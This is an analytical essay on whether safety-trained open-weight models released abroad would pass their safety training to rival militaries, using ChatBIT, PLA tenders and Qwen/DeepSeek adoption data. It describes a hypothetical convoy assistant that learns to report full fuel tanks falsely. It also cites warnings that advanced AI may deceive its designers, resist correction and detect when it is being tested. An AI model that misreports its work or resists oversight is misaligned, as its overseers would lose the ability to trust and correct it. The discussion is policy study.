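# Releasing safety-trained open-weight AI models so that rival states build on them

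## What it would mean for a rival to inherit safety

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have published such models. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and outsiders can only send it requests.

Anyone can download published weights, including the laboratories and armed forces of states that compete with the developer's own. People usually see this as a reason not to publish, but some think it could make a race between states to build powerful AI less dangerous than one in which every side starts from nothing. If the developer trains the model to behave safely before releasing it, a rival that builds on it may inherit the safety along with the capability. Whether this can work depends first on what the downloaded files contain.

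### Weights, and how training shapes them

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes weights in a 2024 report on open models as the values a model has learned during training, which determine what it produces from a given input. The program turns a prompt into numbers, combines these with the weights, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's abilities and habits all come from this arithmetic.

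An open-weight release consists of the weights and the code that runs them. PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?* explains that Meta published both when it released its LLaMA model in February 2023. Such releases usually leave out the training data, which is why many developers refuse to call the models open source. Without that data, a recipient can't look up which examples taught the model to refuse a request, or rerun the safety training with one thing changed.

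A rival that builds on an open-weight model can inherit only the safety built into the weights. Companies that run closed models also filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, distinguishes these external safeguards from those inside the model. A developer can ship filters along with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off.

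Developers train the model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they run it over trillions of word fragments. At each one, the model assigns a probability p to the fragment that comes next, and the training program computes a penalty of −log p and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to help anyone or to decline anything. If asked a question, it may reply with five more, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

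Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Jan Leike, who worked on the process at OpenAI, lists the steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Staff collect prompts and write example answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer uses its scores as a reward for further training. Finally, people evaluate the trained model. If some of the prompts are dangerous and the approved answers decline them, the model learns to decline such prompts. Developers usually label the resulting safety-trained model "chat" or "instruct".

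Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller and more specialised set of data. NTIA points out that this typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the model's refusals, which are not stored separately. Training for one purpose can therefore disturb what the weights did for another, and a model can lose safety that nobody meant to remove.

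### Two meanings of "base"

Developers mostly use "base model" to mean the pretrained model. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on how safety training affects usefulness, uses the term this way when it contrasts GPT-4 with "gpt-4-base". But people also call a model a base because someone else builds on it, as NTIA does when it mentions an open base model that a company customizes into a closed consumer product.

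The hope that a rival will inherit safety depends on the rival starting from a safety-trained model. NTIA would call that model a "base" because someone else builds on it, but developers usually use "base model" to mean the version with no safety training. A reader who doesn't know the developers' usage could therefore take "the rival built on their base model" as good news about safety, when it means that the rival used the version without safety training. Many releases include both versions, so the recipient chooses which one to build on.

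### The argument for release

The case for release begins with the effort it takes to make a model safe, which a less careful developer can skip. Writers on AI safety call this burden an "alignment tax" or "alignment cost". Leike splits it into lost performance, development expense and delay. He measures lost performance by the extra computation a safer model needs to do as well as a less safe one. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. His rough guess is that InstructGPT, OpenAI's first model of this kind, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The delay for GPT-3 was about nine months, and OpenAI later cut it to about three by reusing data and code.

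These figures come from an early generation of models, and much of the work they cover went into making the model helpful, but they still give a sense of proportion. Leike guessed that post-training made up between a twentieth and a sixth of the combined cost. If so, a download mostly saves its recipient the cost of building capability, and that saving can speed up a race as well as make it safer.

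A state that fears losing a race has reason to skip safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental tasks) is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models the same problem formally. Each competitor trades safety against its own performance, but a disaster would hit all of them, so a competitor that neglects safety keeps the whole gain while bearing only part of the risk.

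Helping a rival is also rational because the disaster would be shared. Rendall and his co-authors argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent system, so every state has a reason to spread whatever solves the problem. Their precedent is the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They think that if one state finds and shares a way to keep advanced AI under control, others are likely to adopt it.

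That precedent supports sharing knowledge, but publishing a safety-trained model also shares a working system, which is closer to handing over the warhead with the lock already fitted. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, provided it does not spill over too far into other kinds of openness. An open-weight release goes well beyond openness about safety. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* instead proposes publishing the safety methods and keeping the capable systems private. That separation is imperfect because some safety techniques also improve performance, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes of training on human preferences.

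Unlike a published method, released weights come with the safety training already done, so the recipient avoids the expense and delay of development. The recipient still loses performance, because a model that declines half of a military planner's questions will also decline them on the rival's computers.

Whether the saving would change what a rival does depends on four quantities. Let D be the money and time needed to add safety, P the value of the performance lost by adding it, V the value of safety to the rival, and R the trouble of removing it from a downloaded model. A rival working alone adds safety only if V > D + P. A rival that downloads a safety-trained model avoids D and keeps the safety if V + R > P. Release therefore changes the outcome only for rivals whose V lies between P − R and D + P. Rivals above that range would have added safety anyway, and those below it remove it from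 the model they download.

With D at 10, P at 2, R at 1 and V at 5, the rival would not build the safety itself (V < D + P, or 5 < 12) but would keep it if the model came with it (V + R > P, or 6 > 2). The second result depends on the safety staying in place unless someone makes the effort to remove it. If ordinary adaptation erodes the safety, the rival must spend a further amount M on keeping or repairing it, and the condition becomes V > P + M. With M at 4, the same rival would let the safety go (5 < 6).

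An objection from the opposite direction is that rivals would do much of this training anyway. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment training has made nearly all leading models more capable, with GPT-4 far more useful than its pretrained version. If P is negative, rivals have a selfish reason to do the training themselves, and release adds little safety. The objection seems right for the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, but it is less convincing for refusals. Leike, who also thinks alignment has often improved performance overall, allows that content restrictions may make a model less useful when it turns down legitimate work. One model can thus combine instruction-following that every rival wants with refusals that some would rather do without.

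### Four links

For a release to make a rival's AI safer, all of the following have to hold:

1. The rival uses the weights.
2. It starts from a safety-trained version.
3. The safety survives the changes the rival makes.
4. The safety that survives is of the kind that prevents catastrophe.

The chance that a rival inherits safety is the product of the chances that each link holds, given that the earlier ones held. If four links each had a 70% chance of holding, the overall chance would be 24%. Nobody has real numbers for these chances, and they would differ a lot between recipients. But because the chances multiply, the overall chance can be low even if one link is very likely to hold.

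Suppose a hypothetical naval laboratory wants an assistant to plan supply convoys, and a foreign company has just published a strong model in pretrained and chat versions. The laboratory's superiors may forbid foreign weights, or a domestic model may suit it better, in which case it inherits nothing from the release. Military researchers do sometimes use foreign models, however, as Chinese researchers did when they built ChatBIT on a model from Meta. If the laboratory downloads the release, its engineers may choose the pretrained version because they plan to do their own instruction training. They would then get the model's capabilities without the company's safety training.

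Suppose the navy fine-tunes the chat version on 40,000 old convoy orders, and the model becomes more willing to comply with anything phrased as an order, even though the training data contains nothing harmful. Or suppose the refusals survive fine-tuning, and the assistant still declines to explain how to make nerve gas. But the engineers gave high marks to plans that showed every ship fully fuelled, so the assistant has learned to report full tanks whether or not they are full. It would pass a test that used a list of harmful requests, and the navy would discover the false fuel reports only when its ships were at sea.

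### Refusals and dispositions

The convoy assistant kept one of two sorts of safety, refusals and dispositions, and lost the other. A refusal is a response to a particular request, such as declining to give someone a nerve gas recipe. A disposition is a general tendency across all sorts of tasks, such as the model's tendency to report truthfully what it has done, or to accept correction and shutdown from the people responsible for it.

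Refusals hinder people who want to do harm with the model, while dispositions matter when the system causes harm that the people in charge don't want. Rendall and colleagues describe the second danger when they warn that a superintelligent system with goals of its own would have incentives to deceive its designers and resist their attempts to correct it. Rivals share an interest only in preventing this second danger, because a state that uses AI to plan an attack has no reason to want a model that refuses to help.

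A military user therefore has good reason to remove refusals. Its staff routinely ask about explosives, targets and weak points in other people's networks, and a model that declines to answer is useless to them for that work. They also have good reason to want a model that reports truthfully to its own commanders and stops when told to. Their interest in honesty is narrower than a civilian developer's, since armed forces also deceive their enemies and may want help doing so. But honesty toward their own commanders, which they would want to keep, is roughly the part that bears on loss of control.

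This is the most promising feature of the idea and also the hardest to check. Most published tests of whether safety survives further training measure the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests on a list that the model carries out. A high rate after fine-tuning shows that the model no longer refuses, but not whether it has also become less honest, and a low rate doesn't prove that it was ever honest. Testing for a disposition is harder because the tester has to create a situation in which lying or resisting would benefit the model, and Rendall and colleagues note that the strongest models can frequently tell when they are being tested. They add that training rewards what a system does, while why it does it remains largely unknown. A developer may therefore publish a model that reliably refuses harmful requests without knowing whether it has the dispositions that a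 rival is supposed to inherit.

### Three kinds of recipient

Whether a rival inherits a model's safety depends heavily on what the rival wants. A willing recipient values the safety and would keep it if it could. A release saves such a laboratory real work, but its engineers still need the skill to notice when fine-tuning has damaged the model's safety and to repair it.

An indifferent recipient doesn't think about safety and only wants a model that does its job. It won't make an effort to remove refusals or restore them, so it accepts whatever ordinary adaptation does to the model. The hope of inheritance is most appealing in this case, because the recipient's model would be safe without anyone having to persuade the recipient to make it so.

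If a recipient wants to remove a model's safety training, the only protection is the difficulty of removing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so technical defences can at best make removal laborious. That is unlikely to do much to deter a state's armed forces.

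One organisation can fit more than one of these descriptions. The invented navy is hostile to refusals, willing to inherit honest fuel reporting, and probably indifferent to most other things its assistant learned from the company. The laboratory that downloads a model is also not always the one that uses it. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions, and a single careless or hostile party along the way can change what everyone after it receives.

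The original developer cannot choose among these recipients, and after release it cannot do much to help the willing ones. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it restored the earlier version for all users. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it has published. If safety training turns out to have taught an open-weight model something wrong, each rival that built on the model has inherited the mistake and has to learn of the correction, trust it and install it.

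## Which weights Chinese military researchers have built on

ChatBIT, a Chinese model that answers questions about military intelligence, is the best-documented case of a rival's military researchers building on foreign open weights. Critics of open release often cite it to show what published weights can give a competitor. It also helps test whether a rival starts from a safety-trained model, because the researchers named the Meta model they built on, and Meta's papers describe its training.

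### ChatBIT

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) presented the language model ChatBIT in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, a paper in a Chinese defence technology journal. The six authors came from the Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University and two institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They worked on open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public material such as news reports and which is unrelated to open-source software. They wanted a language model to help with this work, but found that existing models made up too many facts to be reliable.

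The researchers collected about 100,000 military dialogue records from the internet and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-13B on them. They compared the result with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that academics, mostly at American universities, had made from the same model.

The comparison used four standard scores for overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. BLEU measures how many of the word sequences in the model's answer also occur in the reference. ROUGE-1 measures shared single words, ROUGE-2 measures shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L.

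These modest gains are what one would expect. ChatBIT was trained on military dialogues and Vicuna was not, so ChatBIT was more likely to use the vocabulary of a military reference answer, whether or not it understood the subject better. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) gives an example from the ChatBIT paper where the difference went beyond vocabulary. When asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the laboratory's work correctly and Vicuna got it wrong. None of the four scores measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and they are a poor guide to whether its answers are true.

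Nobody has measured ChatBIT at 90% of GPT-4's ability, though that figure also circulates. It comes from a test of a different model, Vicuna. The Vicuna Team (2023) put 80 questions to several chatbots and had GPT-4 mark the answers out of ten. Vicuna's marks totalled 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693, so the comparison was with ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was the judge. The team called the exercise "fun and non-scientific". Cheung then wrote that Vicuna had allegedly achieved roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance, and Reuters reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models about 90% as capable as "ChatGPT-4", which is easy to misread as a score for ChatBIT.

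### Which Llama it was

Accounts of ChatBIT disagree about which model it was built on, which matters for what safety training it could have inherited. Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B. The Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang wrote in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the researchers had used "Llama 2 13B" and that Meta had released it in February 2023. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, also names Llama 2.

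The date points to the original LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. Llama 2 followed in July. Cheung's account has the same problem. He links ChatBIT's base to Llama 2, but he says it was trained on one trillion tokens (word fragments) and cites the first LLaMA paper. Meta trained the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on one trillion tokens and the Llama 2 model of the same size on two trillion. Unless the researchers misnamed their own model, they used the first generation.

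Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, describe training the model to predict a large body of public text, mostly web pages, with some computer code, Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. They filtered the web pages for language and quality. Meta released the model to researchers with no further training. Five months later Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, listed the first LLaMA among public releases of pretrained models and contrasted these with closed products such as ChatGPT, which are "heavily fine-tuned to align with human preferences". They wrote that this fine-tuning greatly improves safety.

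By the researchers' own account, ChatBIT had no safety training to inherit, because they built it on LLaMA-13B, which had only been pretrained. The English version of the abstract calls the starting point a "base question answering model", which could suggest a chatbot, but the Chinese version says only that the researchers used LLaMA-13B as the foundation.

If the researchers had used Llama 2, whether they had built on a safety-trained model would depend on which version they downloaded. Meta published each size of Llama 2 in two versions, a pretrained model and a safety-trained one called Llama 2-Chat. The chat version went through the usual post-training on example answers and human preferences. One example answer is a polite refusal to insult a user who asked for a brutal, foul-mouthed "roast". Meta's staff also tested the models by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the company held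 back a 34-billion-parameter model because it had not had enough time for that testing.

Meta had tested the safety of Llama 2-Chat only in English, and advised anyone deploying it to do safety testing and tuning for their own application. A Chinese-speaking laboratory that took the model would have received safety training that Meta had not tested in Chinese.

ChatBIT's makers did inherit capability, and at a very low price. According to the Vicuna Team, training LLaMA-13B took 135,000 hours of work by a graphics processor (GPU). The team's own fine-tuning took eight GPUs one day, or 192 GPU-hours, about a seven-hundredth as much, and cost around $300. ChatBIT's dataset was similar in size, so its fine-tuning probably cost about the same.

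Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper when describing low-rank adaptation, a method that keeps the cost down. A model stores its weights in tables called matrices. In LLaMA-13B, many of these measure 5,120 by 5,120 and hold about 26 million weights each. An engineer using low-rank adaptation leaves such a matrix, W, unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of W, so it still relies on the original weights. If B measures 5,120 by 8 and A measures 8 by 5,120, the engineer trains only 81,920 numbers, about 0.3% as many as W contains.

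Joelle Pineau, then a vice president for AI research at Meta, questioned ChatBIT's significance, telling Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her point about how little the researchers added is fair, but it also means that nearly everything the model could do came from Meta.

### Other work on Llama

Researchers at two of China's largest arms makers have also used Llama. Those at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) applied Llama 2 to jamming enemy radar from aircraft. In the system Cheung describes, the language model picks the overall settings for the jamming, and a smaller AI system that learns by trial and error makes moment-to-moment adjustments as the opponent manoeuvres. In a simulation, the combination scored about 25 to 31% higher on the researchers' own measure of successful jamming.

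Researchers at an institute of the China North Industries Group (NORINCO) used the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, to control the simulated soldiers and vehicles in training exercises. Scripted opponents tend to be predictable, so the researchers hoped a language model would react to terrain and threats more like a human commander.

| Work | Model named | Could it contain Meta's safety training? |
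|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, question answering (2024) | LLaMA-13B | No, Meta released only a pretrained model |
| NORINCO, simulated forces (August 2024) | Llama 2-70B | Only if they took the chat version |
| AVIC, radar jamming (October 2024) | Llama 2 | Only if they took the chat version |

Cheung does not record whether AVIC and NORINCO used the pretrained or the chat version. For AVIC the difference may not have mattered much, since a request to choose a radar frequency doesn't look like the harmful requests that chat models learn to refuse. For NORINCO it might have mattered more, because simulated soldiers have to shoot, which a chat model might refuse to make them do. Cheung cites the NORINCO paper for the use of training on human preferences to make a model behave suitably in simulated exercises. Meta used the same kind of training to make Llama 2-Chat safe. If the NORINCO team started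 from the chat version, they then trained it towards preferences other than Meta's.

### Meta's licence

Meta's terms prohibit using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and for developing weapons. When Pomfret and Pang asked about ChatBIT, Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, replied that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers", and the journalists pointed out that Meta has few ways to enforce them once the weights are public.

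In November 2024, the month Reuters published its story, Meta began allowing government agencies and defence contractors in the United States and some allied countries to use Llama. Meta still barred the PLA from using it, but the ban had not stopped researchers from building ChatBIT on Llama.

Meta's licence bans military use, so if the PLA had obeyed it, the PLA would have inherited nothing from the model's training, good or bad. Releasing a model with such a ban makes sense as a way to limit legal and political blame. But anyone who argues for release because a rival's armed forces will inherit the model's safety training has to either assume that the rival will break the ban or write terms that permit its military to use the model.

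### The turn to domestic models

By late 2024 PLA researchers were naming Chinese models alongside Meta's. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) examined articles, patent applications and purchasing records. He concluded that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" used foreign and domestic models for intelligence work, including foreign models from Meta, OpenAI and the research collaboration BigScience, and domestic ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University.

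Geng Guotong, of the Academy of Military Sciences, co-wrote the ChatBIT paper. In December 2024 he and his colleagues applied for a patent on a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. The application lists Llama and BigScience's BLOOM as possible models, along with three Chinese ones: ChatGLM from Zhipu and Tsinghua, Alibaba's Qwen, and a model from Baichuan.

In October 2024, two months after one NORINCO institute presented the work on Llama 2, another applied for a patent on a military intelligence model based on the Chinese model ChatGLM. Its engineers proposed to fine-tune the model on data from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images and public sources, with military specialists checking part of the training material.

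During 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek pulled ahead. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records and, in a report carried by the Taipei Times, counted a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and only one that referred to Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. Reuters could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders, which may explain the difference. Both numbers are tiny for a procurement platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

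Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have the largest collection of tenders. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. None was for a major weapons system, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. The collection covers every kind of AI, from image recognition to drones, so its size is little evidence of demand for language models in particular. McFaul and Bresnick's later article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, covers three years of documents. They report requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and note that many documents require domestic technology.

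In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint investigation, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has posted in full. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account of the investigation by the news agency IANS, reports that the committees found a notice from October 2024 seeking Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, and one from January 2026 seeking servers for developing a command system with Qwen and DeepSeek. A document issued in May named four families of models that had to run on a network without internet access: DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax. All the models named in these notices are Chinese.

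Some of the apparent shift may come from comparing different kinds of record. The Llama cases are mostly research papers, and researchers can pick whatever model is convenient. The DeepSeek cases are mostly tenders, in which officials say what the army will pay for, and officials have political reasons to specify a Chinese product that researchers may not share. Still, patent applications that mix Llama and DeepSeek, and a growing number of DeepSeek notices through 2025, make it hard to attribute the whole shift to this difference.

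### Why the PLA prefers them

When Meta released LLaMA, few open models came close to it. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single GPU. By 2025 Chinese companies were publishing strong models of their own, and these had practical advantages for the PLA. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers complained that Llama was trained on too little Chinese text and was weak on military subjects. They could fix some of this by fine-tuning, but a model trained on more Chinese text from the start needs less fine-tuning.

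PLA writers also describe DeepSeek as an achievement in "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology, and say it runs well on Chinese-made chips. An army that expects to lose access to foreign suppliers in a war has good reason to value this, although weights it had already downloaded would keep working whatever their developer's government decided.

There is also an ideological objection to inheriting a foreign model's safety training. Haver describes a 2024 article in which researchers at China's police university warned that ChatGPT could carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. ChatGPT is a closed American model, but the same worry applies to any model that a foreign company has trained to give approved answers. Safety training teaches a model which requests to decline and how to discuss sensitive subjects, and a foreign government may see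 that as political influence it needs to remove. A pretrained model has the slant of its training text, but nobody has trained it to give a foreign company's preferred answers, which gives a suspicious recipient another reason to choose the version without safety training.

The same literature contains some evidence that PLA researchers want some kinds of safe behaviour. Jamestown cites specialists at an army artillery academy who found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes produced high-risk tactical advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments". Other PLA authors want oversight measures that preserve human authority. These researchers would probably welcome a model disposed to judge targets soberly and defer to its commanders. But refusals would get in the way on a training range for cyber operations, where one of the notices in the House investigation called for DeepSeek to support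 "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

### What tenders and papers cannot show

A tender shows what a buyer wanted, but not whether anyone built or used the product. Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products in the records it examined, and the House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Pomfret and Pang found no statement of whether ChatBIT had entered service. Public records also omit classified contracts, which presumably include some of the most important systems.

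Patents are even weaker evidence. In September 2024, another institute of the Academy of Military Sciences applied for a patent on summarising intelligence reports. The application refers to more than ten models, including DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, which Touvron and colleagues had listed in their LLaMA paper as not publicly available. The applicants are very unlikely to have run these two models, so patent applicants may name a model only to broaden their claim. Haver adds that companies selling AI to the military have an incentive to exaggerate what it can do.

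These documents usually name only a family of models, such as "DeepSeek" or "Qwen", without specifying whether the contractor will deploy a pretrained or a safety-trained version, or what further training it will do. This is the biggest gap in the evidence on inheritance. An ordinary chat model with its refusals left in would suit the work described in some notices, such as help with writing medical records, but nothing in the public record shows whether the contractors leave them in.

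A model that appears to be Chinese may also contain foreign weights. McFaul and Bresnick found that a PLA laboratory asked in May 2025 for sixteen advanced Nvidia chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. "DeepSeek-70B" most likely refers to the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models. If so, the laboratory was asking to run a model derived from American weights.

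### Chinese rules on underlying models

Chinese regulation also steers companies towards domestic models. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published basic security requirements for generative AI services (TC260-003). These required a company that builds its service on another firm's model to use one registered with the authorities. A Chinese company offering the public a chatbot built on unregistered Llama weights would therefore not have met the requirements. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document in November 2025.

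Neither the newer standard nor the older document applies to the cases in this section. Both support the government's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The researchers who built ChatBIT could therefore use an unregistered foreign model without breaking the measures, and so can a contractor working on a closed military network.

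The rules may still affect the PLA through its suppliers. Jamestown found that private firms had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. A private supplier that must use registered models for its public products has little reason to maintain separate military products built on foreign weights.

### The room left for a foreign model

A military laboratory has reason to use foreign weights when their advantage over the best domestic ones outweighs the political and practical drawbacks. In 2023 the first LLaMA had that advantage for at least some Chinese researchers. It would be much harder for an American release to have it now. The House committees found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance, and Americans now do much of the borrowing. American companies such as Airbnb run customised versions of Qwen, a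 Chinese model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Qwen had over 100,000 derivative models worldwide.

The strategy could still have some effect in research. Scientists at Chinese military universities try out many models, and some would certainly try a strong foreign release. A few might choose the safety-trained version because it already follows instructions. But a laboratory experiment is far from a fielded system, and many PLA tenders require domestic technology, which would stop a good number of these projects before they were fielded.

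Chinese military researchers still train models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation that doesn't require the weights. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found widespread use of the method, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Researchers at one PLA unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise military software, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could work inside a closed network. At the North University of China, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for a system that monitors social media, although Anthropic does not sell access in China. Anthropic warned that models made this way may lose the original's safeguards. That seems likely when a model is trained only on code summaries or labelled posts, which contain few examples of the original model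 refusing anything.

A foreign developer could make the PLA more likely to build on its weights by publishing a model far ahead of anything Chinese companies offer, but such a release would also give the PLA the most capability. With today's models, the safety of the PLA's AI depends mainly on how DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers train their models, and on how military contractors then modify them. American safety training could still reach the PLA through Chinese models built on American weights, if it survived both the Chinese developer's and the contractor's changes.

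## How far Qwen and DeepSeek weights have spread, and what travels with them

Companies outside China now build on Chinese open weights much as the ChatBIT team built on Llama. Their developers trained these models under Chinese political constraints, which few foreign adopters want and many never think about. How that training fared abroad is the closest thing to a real test of whether open weights can carry one country's values to another.

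### Counting reuse

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. It measured derivatives, downloads and traffic, which give rather different pictures of who leads.

Derivatives, which are models fine-tuned from an existing model, bear most directly on inheritance. People who upload one can tag it with the name of the model they started from. Lambert and Brand counted the tagged models with more than five downloads, leaving out copies merely converted to run on people's own computers. Qwen's share of each month's new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Qwen's February 2026 figure may be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, but its share had been 40% or more since May 2025. All Chinese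 developers together had 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, so DeepSeek's share was tiny.

Luong's figure of over 100,000 Qwen derivatives, from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, is out of date. Constellation Research quotes a later count of 151,448 from Hugging Face's August 2026 report, with 180 to 210 new derivatives a day since January. Counting back at that rate gives about 110,000 at the start of the year, so the two figures are consistent. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there are over 300,000, presumably using a looser definition.

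Even a careful count of derivatives misses those that are never uploaded, such as a version of Qwen fine-tuned by a company for its own product or by an army. *Guided Intelligence*, a study of Chinese AI and propaganda by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that the licences of Chinese open models don't require a company to disclose which model it used.

Qwen also leads in downloads, with 942 million by March 2026, about twice as many as Llama. But Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, so a bank that fetches a model once and uses it to serve a million customers counts once, while an automated software test that fetches a small model every hour counts thousands of times. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from six rival developers combined, including OpenAI and Mistral. Alibaba claims 3 billion downloads in six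 months, over three times what Lambert and Brand had counted for Qwen in more than two years. I would trust these numbers for little more than rough rankings.

Lambert and Brand measured traffic with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models hosted by many companies. Chinese models' share of the text that open models processed there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. DeepSeek does far better on this measure, with up to 75.6% of the traffic in June 2025 and 31.1% in January 2026. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month and exclude models that companies or ministries run on their own machines.

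People tend to build on Qwen but use DeepSeek unmodified. Those who use DeepSeek through a hosting service therefore get all of its original training, while users of a Qwen derivative get whatever remains of Qwen's training after another developer has modified the model.

American open-weight models can still become widely used. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, six times as many as any other model of roughly its size.

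Lambert and Brand's lists of the most downloaded models also contain some evidence on whether adopters start from a safety-trained version. For six models, both the pretrained and the chat version made the lists:

| Model | Chat version, downloads | Pretrained version, downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.9 million | 21.1 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.6 million | 52.4 million |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.0 million | 42.3 million |
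| Llama-3-70B | 6.1 million | 3.4 million |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 6.1 million | 4.8 million |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.9 million | 20.6 million |

The chat version has more downloads in four cases, but many people download a chat version just to use it, so these figures probably understate how often people who plan further training choose the pretrained one. For the largest model, the pretrained version leads by five to one. Few people can run a model with 405 billion parameters, and those who can resemble a state laboratory more than hobbyists do. But this is only one model, and automated downloads may have distorted its numbers.

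### Why adopters chose them

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the growth of open models to cost and to users' wish for control and privacy. Lambert and Brand think quality strongly affects which open models people choose. The best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024, and because people default to the best model they can get, a small lead in performance can become a large lead in adoption.

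Price explains less of the models' spread than it seems to. The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, found in September 2025 that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But by spring 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI also judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models.

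The licence matters to companies that sell what they build. A news.baeke.info summary (2026) of Hugging Face's August report attributes Qwen's lead partly to its Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use with few conditions, and partly to frequent releases in many sizes. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a more restrictive licence. Willison (2026) quotes a clause that requires some licensees to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

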